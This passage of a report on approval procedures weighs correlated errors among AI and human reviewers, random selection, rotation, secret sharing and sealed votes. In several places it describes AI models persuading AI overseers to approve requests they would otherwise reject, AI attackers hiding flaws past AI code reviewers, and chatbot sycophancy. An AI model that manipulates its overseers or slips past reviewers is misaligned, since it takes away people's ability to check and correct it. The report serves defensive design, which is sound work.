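With nine models, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

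Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on questions from the same collections. By the same measure, the panel was still worth only about two votes. Measures that accounted for disagreement among the human judges gave higher figures, from 2.3 to 6.5, but these were also far below 32.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on such questions. The comparison unfairly favors humans because the study defined the right answer as the one most people gave. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, the study would count their answer as correct and a model's accurate answer as wrong. Many of the questions were also ambiguous, and requests for approval need not be.

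Code review is closer to an approver's work, and the evidence there is more mixed. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI attackers hid security flaws in changes to real software, and three AI reviewers each caught between 85% and 91% of them. In one setting, the two Anthropic reviewers missed mostly the same attacks, while in another, all three missed mostly different ones. Fewer than 3% of the attacks got past all three reviewers. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.2%, but 3% is still much lower than the 9% that the best reviewer missed alone.

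Detection rates also varied with how a reviewer worked. In the setting where the Anthropic models shared their misses, one of them caught about 70% of the attacks when it only read the code and 94% when it ran the code. It may have run the code in easier cases, so this comparison doesn't prove that running it helped. But the attacker's explanation can't change a program's output, so running the code seems more worthwhile than adding a second model to read the same text.

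A panel can also fail because none of its members knows a particular fact. In a small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI reviewers checked software for a medical coding system. One rule says that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the patient's main diagnosis. All four missed a violation of this rule in all five attempts. Two of them came from the same model family, but the other two did no better. Ten more reviewers would probably have missed it too, but one person who knew the coding rules could have caught it.

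It is not yet clear how often an AI author and an AI reviewer share a blind spot in everyday work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that public records rarely show which model an AI product uses or which changes contained defects. Two programs can look quite different and still fail on the same inputs, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes testing directly for shared failures.

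Most of these studies measured honest mistakes, so they may understate the correlation when someone is trying to deceive the reviewers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that all the AI models it tested could get AI overseers to approve requests the overseers would otherwise have rejected. An attacker who can buy access to the models a company uses as reviewers can also practice on them until an argument works on the whole panel.

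### Won't somebody report it?

The more people a campaign approaches, the more likely somebody is to report it. If each person independently has a 10% chance of doing so, an attacker who approaches twenty people has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of being reported at least once. Extra approvers whose signatures add little protection could still be valuable because they might report the attack.

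Reports matter even when one refusal is enough to block the action. Five fixed approvers would all give in to a campaign with h = 0.8 about a third of the time. If nobody reported a failed attempt, the attacker could invent a new story and try again. At least one of three separate attempts would succeed with probability 70%. A report after the first attempt could prevent the other two.

However, the 88% figure is probably too optimistic, because people who don't notice that somebody is manipulating them have nothing to report. A 10% chance might be reasonable for a clumsy phishing email but far too high for subtler influence.

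Reports can be correlated too. Suppose half of all campaigns are crude enough that each person has a 20% chance of reporting them, while the other half are so subtle that nobody notices. The average chance is still 10% per person. But with twenty people, the chance of at least one report is now only 49%, and targeting a thousand people would raise it to just 50%. The extra people mostly add reports of crude campaigns, which one report is enough to expose, and none of them notice the subtle ones.

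An attacker who needs only two signatures, as the Drift hackers did, can stop after targeting two people, which cuts the chance of a report to 19% even if reports are independent.

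## Can diversity, rotation or random selection protect the approvers?

An attacker who knows in advance who will approve a request can spend months manipulating only those people. A company can make this harder by drawing approvers at random or by regularly moving people between posts. It can also choose approvers who are unlikely to all fall for the same story.

### Drawing names from a pool

Suppose 50 people are qualified to approve large transfers, and a computer randomly picks three of them for each request. An attacker has won over 10 of the 50. Of the 19,600 possible groups of three, 120 consist entirely of people the attacker has won over, so the attacker controls all three approvers for about 0.6% of requests. If the same three people approved every transfer, the attacker would need to win over only those three.

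| People the attacker has won over, out of 50 | Controls all three approvers | Controls at least two of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| 25 | 12% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 90% |

The company loses much of the benefit if it accepts any two of the three signatures, and loses more if a requester can withdraw a refused request and resubmit it to three new people. At 9.8% per draw, seven attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds. A refused request should therefore go back to the same approvers, or to a larger group that knows about the refusal.

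Random selection defeats targeting but does almost nothing against mass persuasion. In the campaign model, a message that convinced 80% of people would win over all three fixed approvers about 51% of the time. If the three were instead drawn at random from a pool of 50 people, 40 of whom the message had convinced, the attacker's chance would fall only to 50%.

### Why the names should stay secret

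A random draw protects approvers only until the attacker learns the result. If the company names three approvers on Monday for a decision on Friday, the attacker has four days to manipulate them.

Venice used random selection to protect the electors of its head of state, the doge, from bribery. From 1268 until 1797, the republic's oligarchs chose the doge in ten rounds. They drew 30 names by lot from their Great Council, then cut the 30 to nine by lot. The nine elected 40 people, who were cut to 12 by lot, the 12 elected 25, and so on until a group of 41 chose the doge with at least 25 votes. The lots kept anyone who wanted to bribe the final electors from predicting who they would be (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007, *Electing the Doge of Venice*). Venice also sequestered the voters (Molinari, 2020, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*).

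Drawing lots gives a small corrupt group a chance it would not have in an ordinary vote. By Mowbray and Gollmann's formula, someone who had bribed a fifth of a large electorate would have had about a 7% chance of choosing the doge, even if everyone else united behind a rival, compared with no chance in a simple majority vote. But someone who had bribed 60% would have had only about a 67% chance under the Venetian rules, compared with certainty in a majority vote. Molinari (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, adds that a direct vote requiring more than a simple majority but less than unanimity gives a strong incentive for bribery, because winning over a few voters can be enough to let a minority block the other side's candidate.

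The weakest point was the person drawing the lots. At first an oligarch did it, but in 1328 Venice gave the job to the first boy that a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and arranged for the official to see him first. A company has the same problem if an administrator can rerun the draw until it picks the approvers they want.

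Algorand, a digital payment system, removes the person who draws the lots. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, describe how small committees of users approve each new batch of payments:

1. The system produces a random number that nobody can predict or influence.
2. Each user's computer privately works out from this number whether the user is on the committee. Nobody else can tell.
3. Committee members send out their votes together with proof that they were chosen.
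4. A different committee, chosen in the same way, carries out the next step.

An attacker can identify the members once they vote, but by then it is too late to change their votes. The random number needs careful design, because if the system derived it from the latest payments, an attacker with a thousandth of the money could pick payments that put corrupt users in charge every time. Even with a sound random number, Algorand guarantees security only while honest users hold two-thirds of the money, or make up two-thirds of the users where membership is restricted. Secrecy does not help if the attacker has already corrupted most of the people the system might choose.

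A company could copy the main idea by drawing approvers after the request is final and telling nobody else who they are until they have decided. The secret would be harder to keep than in Algorand, where a member's computer does the work in seconds, because a human approver may need a day and several questions to the requester. The company could pass on the questions without names, but colleagues may still guess who is asking. If only four people understand a certain kind of transfer, the attacker can cultivate all four.

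### Random assignment when the requester still pays

Random selection also stops requesters from choosing a lenient approver. The best field evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that requires highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than taking all the measurements would have cost. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers. When independent engineering colleges measured the same factories, 59% exceeded it.

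For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed how about half of 473 factories were audited. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. False reports that a factory met pollution limits fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

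The trial cannot show how much of this was due to random assignment, because the factories received all the changes together. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needed the others. Without repeat measurements, factories could still have paid auditors on the side, even with central pay. Auditors would still have won business by being known as lenient if measurements were repeated but factories chose their auditors. If the fee had stayed below the cost of the work, randomly assigned auditors would still have had a reason to skip it. Some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, suggests that the accuracy payments also helped on their own.

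A company that draws approvers at random should also make sure that the requester has no influence over the approvers' pay or promotion. At Heartland, a random draw among the chief executive's employees would only have picked another employee who was afraid to question him.

Gujarat's old rules barred an auditor from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row. This rotation did not keep the reports honest, probably because the next auditor also wanted the factory's business.

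### What rotation can and cannot break up

Rotation should work better where corruption depends on a lasting relationship. A briber has to trust that the official will deliver, and the official may hope for more money later. Abbink tested this with a laboratory game in *Staff Rotation* (working paper 1999, journal article 2004). In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer money to another, who then made either a fair decision or one that favored the briber and cost each of the 16 other players a little. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

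When players met a random partner each round, the average bribe was 44% lower than in an earlier experiment with fixed pairs, and players made the harmful decision in 14% of rounds instead of 43%. Bribers could no longer reward a helpful partner in the next round, and players who took a bribe were less likely to do anything in return.

Later experiments broadly agree. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and therefore make fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that players in both countries were more likely to take a bribe and then not do the favor when the briber was a stranger.

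No office could rotate its staff as often as Abbink's players changed partners. The experiments also concern bribery, in which both sides knowingly take part. Deceived approvers do not have to trust a briber to pay them, because they think they are approving an ordinary request.

Data from real frauds also favor rotation, though they are harder to interpret. In ACFE's 2026 survey, the median loss was $65,000 at organizations with job rotation or mandatory vacations and $128,000 at those without. The median fraud lasted 8 months with these policies and 12 months without them.

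These are correlations. Only 8% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had such a policy, compared with 32% of larger ones, and larger organizations tend to have other controls too. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap in losses, because median losses differed much less between small and large organizations, but general good management might. Having a code of conduct also went with a 50% lower median loss, and a written code is unlikely to halve what people steal. The survey also combines rotation with mandatory vacations, so it can't show which of them helped. Vacations that expose ongoing fraud may explain more of the difference than changes of partner.

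### The costs of moving people

According to Abbink, rotation requires more training, leaves officials knowing less about their current cases, and may require higher salaries for people who can do several jobs. Approvers with less expertise can also be easier to manipulate, like the nurses who were ready to give an overdose of a drug they did not know.

Rotation also gives more people a turn at approving. Suppose a company has 20 possible approvers, two of whom are corrupt, and needs two signatures. If it picks one pair at random and keeps it, the chance of picking the corrupt pair is 1 in 190. If it picks a new random pair every month, the chance that the corrupt pair will serve together at some point in two years is about 12%. They would typically have only a month to act, but that is enough time for a single large theft.

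Replacing only some approvers at a time is a reasonable compromise because those who stay can teach the newcomers, though they can also pass on a false belief. *SoK* (2023), a review of committee-based payment systems, describes a similar approach in RapidChain, which replaces only some committee members after each period.

Rotation matters when attackers build trust slowly. If a new approver had taken over at Drift after three months, the hackers would have had to gain that person's trust from the beginning, unless the departing approver had recommended them. Banks that enforce two-week absences forbid colleagues to take instructions from the absent employee. A company could similarly ask new approvers to check important suppliers and partners for themselves before reading their predecessor's opinion.

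### Renewing the shares of a key

Some approvals depend on a secret key that several people hold in shares. Under Shamir's scheme, an attacker who needs three of five shares can steal them one at a time over several years. Proactive secret sharing prevents this by regularly giving every holder a new share of the same key.

In Shamir's straight-line example, say the line crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the secret. It rises by 3 at each step, so the first two people hold 10 and 13. To renew the shares, the holders jointly create a random second line that crosses the axis at zero, and each adds the height of that line at their position to their share. If the second line rises by 2 at each step, the shares become 12 and 17. The line through the new shares still crosses the axis at 7, but an attacker who combines the first person's old share (10) with the second person's new one (17)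 gets a line that crosses at 3 instead.

The attacker therefore has to obtain enough shares within one period. Suppose five people each hold a share, any three shares reveal the key, and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each share in any given month. Without renewal, the attacker has about an 85% chance of holding at least three shares after two years. With monthly renewal, the chance of getting the key in that time is about 3%, provided each theft yields only that month's share and the holders destroy their old ones.

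The holders can also issue new shares of the same key to a different group. If those who remain then destroy their old shares, the shares of those who left become useless. Otherwise, each rotation would add former holders who could still be worth bribing.

However, renewing a share does not change its holder's mind. A holder persuaded to misuse a share in March will receive a new one in April and may use it for the same purpose. An AI that can approach all five holders on the same morning could also finish before the shares are next renewed.

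### Approvers who find different things difficult

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. If the two methods have average failure rates p and q, the chance that both programs fail is

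pq + the covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance measures whether the two methods tend to produce programs that fail on the same inputs. It is never negative for two programs written by the same method, but it can be negative for different methods, so their programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

The same can be true of people. Suppose half of harmful requests rely on forged documents and half on bad investment arguments. An accountant misses 1% of the forgeries and 9% of the bad arguments, while an investment analyst misses 9% of the forgeries and 1% of the bad arguments. Each misses 5% overall, so two approvers whose errors were independent would both fail 0.25% of the time. Two accountants working separately would both fail 0.41% of the time, while an accountant and an analyst would both fail only 0.09% of the time.

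The mixed pair is also safer against an attacker who can choose the method. An attacker facing two accountants would always use a bad argument and succeed 0.81% of the time, whereas either method succeeds only 0.09% of the time against the mixed pair.

These numbers assume that each person is weak where the other is strong, which a company cannot take for granted. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between working differently, producing different programs and failing in different cases. Only the last prevents joint failures. They write that Airbus used different versions of software in several aircraft, and that nobody had reported a catastrophe due to software design faults in systems built this way, but there was too little data to tell how much the extra versions had helped. Boeing decided against different versions for its 777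 because keeping the teams separate would have limited the conversations between engineers that expose mistakes in the requirements.

Differences in *information* probably matter most. Aircraft designers may use instruments that estimate speed from different physical principles, so that one cause is less likely to make them all wrong. Similarly, an approver who checks a supplier's address in a public register has evidence that a forged invoice can't change.

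Different *incentives* help when the danger is pressure or bribery, because an approver with a different boss or employer finds it easier to refuse. But different employers did not help Citibank's three approvers, who all misunderstood the same payment settings. Different *training* might have helped, if one of them had learned the software from its manual.

Giving approvers different AI tools is less certain to help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. No one seems to have published a test of whether assistants from different suppliers mislead approvers in the same way. Having one approver read the original documents without an assistant is probably safer than buying a second assistant.

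Differences visible on an organization chart may add little protection by themselves. Knight and Leveson's programmers came from two universities and still made the same mistakes. A different background is also a drawback if it leaves the approver unable to judge the request. An engineer who knows nothing about loans may approve one simply because the other signatory is an expert.

Diversity can also improve a random draw. Venice did not allow two members of the same family in any of its electoral groups. Suppose the pool of 50 consists of five departments with 10 people each, and the attacker's 10 people are one whole department that trusts the same adviser. If the company draws three people from three different departments, the attacker can control at most one of them. If the attacker has instead won over two people in each department, the rule slightly raises the chance of controlling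 at least two of the three, from 9.8% to 10.4%.

### Three kinds of attack

| | Bribing chosen approvers | Building trust over months | One message that convinces nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, with secret names | Strong protection if the pool is large | Good protection unless the attacker befriends much of the pool | Almost none |
| Rotation | Good protection against repeated deals, less against a single theft | Some, if newcomers judge for themselves | Almost none |
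| Diversity | Some, if approvers have different bosses and incentives | Some, if one approver is outside the attacker's circle | The best of the three, but only if somebody has evidence against the message |

Random selection seems the best first choice against bribery. If the pool is large, an attacker must offer bribes to many people, any of whom may report it. Rotation is more useful when the pool of experts is too small for random selection to conceal who might be chosen.

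If a message convinces 80% of people, replacing the approvers only brings in others who are just as likely to believe it. Including one person who has evidence against the message would help much more. If that evidence lowers one of three approvers' chance of being convinced to 10%, all three will approve about 6% of the time instead of 51%.

The company has to decide what evidence to give the approver before it knows what a manipulative message will say. It can at least choose facts that most false stories about a payment would have to contradict, such as who owns the receiving account and whether the goods arrived. It can also have the approver get these facts from someone other than the requester.

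## Which approval procedures keep judgments separate, and what do they cost?

Choosing approvers carefully does little good if they all read the requester's briefing and watch one another vote. A good procedure keeps their judgments apart until each has decided. Suppose a company's treasurer asks to move $40 million of reserves into a new fund, and three people must approve:

1. The treasurer submits the request, and the system locks its terms.
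2. Each approver gets evidence that the treasurer did not supply. One takes the fund's accounts from a public register, another telephones the bank that holds its assets, and the third asks an outside adviser about the risks.
3. Each approver reads the actual payment instruction on a device separate from the computer that displayed the request.
4. Each records a decision and a reason before seeing anyone else's.
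5. The system reveals the decisions together, and one refusal blocks the transfer. The treasurer learns only that the request failed. A reviewer from another department reads the reasons.

### Separate evidence

Giving approvers separate evidence and devices helps prevent one false display, like the altered web page at Bybit, from deceiving them all. Support for this practice comes more from actual thefts than from experiments. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, for example, outside banks with their own information stopped most of the payments. After the Drift theft, Crowell & Moring advised companies to give approvers complete, independently verified information about what they are authorizing.

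The approver should use a telephone number or register that the company already knew, as in a bank's call-back check. A known channel can still fail, as the New York Fed's messages to Dhaka did, so the approver should hold the transfer if nobody answers.

A telephone call is better for checking facts than judgments. The bank will confirm that the fund's account exists even if the fund is a bad investment. If someone has convinced the treasurer, the outside adviser is more useful, as long as the adviser has not already heard the treasurer's case.

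Splitting the evidence can also prevent either approver from seeing the whole problem. The accounts might show that the fund owns a single building, while the adviser might know that the building is empty. Approvers should therefore talk to each other after recording their decisions.

### Decide first, then talk

In the 1950s, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with three assistants who gave wrong answers on 24 trials (*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*). Participants who sat with the assistants gave the same wrong answer an average of 7.1 times, compared with 1.7 times for those who first wrote their own answer on paper.

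Anonymity helped much less. Participants behind partitions who wrote nothing down still averaged 5.9 errors. Those who wrote their answers on a pad and later erased them averaged 3.9, compared with 1.4 for those who wrote on paper. The groups had only 11 to 15 people each, but the differences were large. An approval system should therefore keep the original decision even if the approver later changes it.

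Deutsch and Gerard also offered some groups theater tickets if their members made few errors in total. Participants in these groups averaged 12.5 errors, more than twice as many as others behind partitions who had no such offer. A shared bonus could similarly make approvers reluctant to disagree.

Second checks in forensic laboratories are closer to an approver's work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of such checks on firearms evidence. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. Knowing it had more effect when the first examiner was senior. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes.

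Errors are not fully independent even when people decide separately. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second examiner working separately would disagree with 81% of missed fingerprint matches and repeat the other 19%. That 19% is about twice the rate at which examiners missed matches overall, which was about 9%.

### Who should see the votes?

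Approvers should not see each other's votes until everyone has decided, but it is less clear whether anyone else should see them. Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested committees of two students who could talk before voting and could change the status quo only if both agreed. Members earned more if an observer thought they were well informed.

| What the observer saw | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All errors |
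|---|---|---|---|
| Only the committee's decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The discussion and each vote | 16% | 51% | 33% |

When the observer was watching, more than half of the members who claimed to be well informed were lying. They shared less information and found it harder to agree on a change. A company that fears a wrong approval much more than a wrong refusal might accept this worse judgment in exchange for safety.

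Bribery is a stronger reason to keep votes secret. Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at almost no cost. Suppose approval takes three of five votes. The briber promises each member a fortune for a yes vote that proves decisive and a trivial sum for one that doesn't. Each member then does best to vote yes, and when all five do, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays almost nothing. The scheme works only if the briber can verify how each member voted, and it fails when approval must be unanimous, because every vote is then decisive.

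A quorum can make ordinary bribes cheaper too. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models members who dislike a proposal to different degrees. Suppose approving it would cost each of three members between zero and $100,000, and two votes are enough. A briber who pays only two members must offer $200,000 in total to be certain of success. Bribing all three costs only about $89,000, because each member expects the proposal to pass anyway and will accept less. If all three had to consent, the price would be $300,000. The model assumes that members know about one another's bribes and that nobody reports them.

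The same model gives a slight reason to avoid simultaneous votes, since bribing a small committee would cost more if its members voted in turn. But voting in turn lets later members copy earlier members' mistakes, which seems the bigger problem if the main danger is deception.

A sensible compromise is to hide individual votes from the requester and outsiders but keep a named record for auditors. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2023) found that public votes lead to better decisions when members are strongly biased, and that secret votes work better when they are not. Auditors therefore have most reason to look at names when approvers have a personal stake.

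### A dissenter who means it

Committees often ask one member to argue against a proposal as devil's advocate, so that the group hears an objection even if no one actually disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three versions of this role with a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did.

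The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one such experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants read arguments about how much compensation someone should receive. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions, but some participants believed the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play a role. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. A committee that appoints a devil's advocate could therefore become more confident in a bad proposal.

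Assigned dissent may still have some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* that groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used another formal method of disagreement, but took longer. The comparison does not show whether either method is better than having no formal method. None of these experiments tested whether dissent helps a group detect manipulation.

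Sealed decisions can reveal real dissenters. If one approver wrote "refuse" before the discussion, the others know the objection is sincere. If all three approved, asking someone to find out who owns the receiving account is probably more useful than asking them to feign doubt.

### Refusing without an argument

Approvers are harder to pressure when they don't have to justify a refusal to the requester, which might have helped the staff at Heartland. Withholding the reason also keeps a manipulator from learning what to fix. The Bangladesh Bank hackers learned what to fix from the New York Fed's first rejection.

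No study seems to have tested this rule directly, and it makes life harder for honest requesters. The reviewer can help by telling them about simple problems, such as a missing contract, without naming the approver. The corrected request should go back to the same three people. With so few approvers, the treasurer may still guess who refused, which is another reason to give the treasurer no say in the approvers' pay.

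### Should approvers use AI?

AI help can improve each approver's judgment while making the approvers less independent. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money. A chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the side a person already favored than against it. People who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, though most experts had expected such flattery to push them further apart. Accuracy on questions with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

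Three approvers who consult the same assistant may move toward the same mistake, and sealing their votes will not prevent it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source.

Using assistants from different suppliers would protect against a fault or hidden instruction in one supplier's product, but less against mistakes that models share. In Kohli's panel, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

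The AI could instead make a separate judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared people who received AI advice with a system in which a person and an AI judged separately and a second person settled disagreements. The system with separate judgments was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate.

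But when the AI was wrong, this system was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. The second person sided with the AI's wrong answer more than half the time. The system was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so that result offers little assurance if somebody has manipulated the AI.

For dangerous actions, a company could let the AI's refusal block a request but never let its approval replace a person's. This would hold up many difficult requests, since the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of the cases that Berger and colleagues studied. A less disruptive arrangement is to have one approver work without AI and the others record a first decision before opening an assistant. The unaided approver will probably be slower and may make more mistakes, but those mistakes will differ from the ones the AI-assisted approvers make.

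### Who can change the rules?

If a transfer needs three approvers but one administrator can appoint them, an attacker only needs to manipulate the administrator. At Drift and Bybit, changing who controlled the system took no more signatures than an ordinary action.

Changing the quorum or the list of approvers should require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action those approvers can authorize. Suppose an attacker has won over two of five approvers and needs a third. If two approvers can replace a colleague, the attacker can use them to appoint an accomplice. Rule changes are rarely urgent, so they also suit the 24-to-72-hour delay that Crowell & Moring suggest for major transactions. Everyone should be notified of the change, especially the approvers who did not sign it.

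The requirement can also be too strict. If removing an approver takes all five votes, a compromised approver can veto their own removal, and one approver's death could make the list impossible to change. Requiring only the other four to agree would avoid both problems.

Emergency powers need similar limits, since a manipulator may invent an emergency. The person who asks for the action should not be able to declare the emergency. The declaration should expire within hours, alert all the approvers, and cover only a short list of actions written in advance. It should never allow anyone to change the approval rules. If an executive can single-handedly override a refusal, that executive's requests need only one person's approval, even if company policy requires more. An override should require approval from people who do not report to the executive, such as outside directors.

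### What wrongful refusals cost

Each additional required approver raises the chance that someone will refuse a sound request. If each of n approvers independently refuses 5% of sound requests, a rule that requires all of them to approve blocks a sound request with probability 1 − 0.95^n.

| Consents required | Sound requests blocked |
|---|---|
| One approver | 5% |
| Both of two | 10% |
| All of three | 14% |
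| All of five | 23% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% |

Independence makes this problem worse. If all five approvers refused the same requests, unanimity would block only 5%. Approvers who see separate evidence have different reasons to refuse, and some of those reasons will be wrong.

Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a year, of which 10 are harmful, and each wrongful refusal costs $500 in staff time and delay. Requiring five approvers instead of two adds about 1,290 wrongful refusals a year, costing roughly $640,000. If 1% of harmful requests come with a campaign that persuades 80% of approvers, as in the earlier example, the three extra approvers prevent about 0.03 harmful approvals a year. They are worth the money only if a harmful approval costs more than about $20 million. A transfer like Bybit's might justify five approvers, but ordinary invoices would not.

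The calculation leaves out the approvers' time and the ways frustrated employees may get around a rule, such as sharing passwords, splitting a payment to stay under a limit, or calling everything urgent. A strict procedure for a few dangerous actions is probably safer than one that covers so much that people learn to evade it.

### Stopping should be easier than starting

Requiring unanimous approval also lets a compromised approver block an emergency response. Suppose a company discovers that a thief is emptying an account, and two people must agree to freeze it. If each is independently reachable and willing 80% of the time, they will freeze it in 64% of cases. If either can act alone, the account will be frozen in 96% of cases, and one person working for the thief cannot block the other. Drift had no emergency stop, according to Crowell & Moring. The US Air Force lets one official suspend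 somebody from nuclear duty immediately but requires two to decertify them.

A wrongful stop is usually easier to undo than a theft, but it still does harm. If each of five people needlessly halts payments on 1% of days, the company will lose about 18 days of payments a year. An attacker could also persuade one of them to freeze the normal system so that staff turn to a weaker backup. A single person's stop should therefore last only a few hours unless others agree to extend it, and the backup should require the same approvals as the normal system.

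Stopping something can also cause harm. Switching off a monitoring system removes a protection, and cutting power to a hospital could kill patients. The number of approvals an action needs should depend on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Freezing a transfer for three hours might need one person, while releasing it should need all three approvers.
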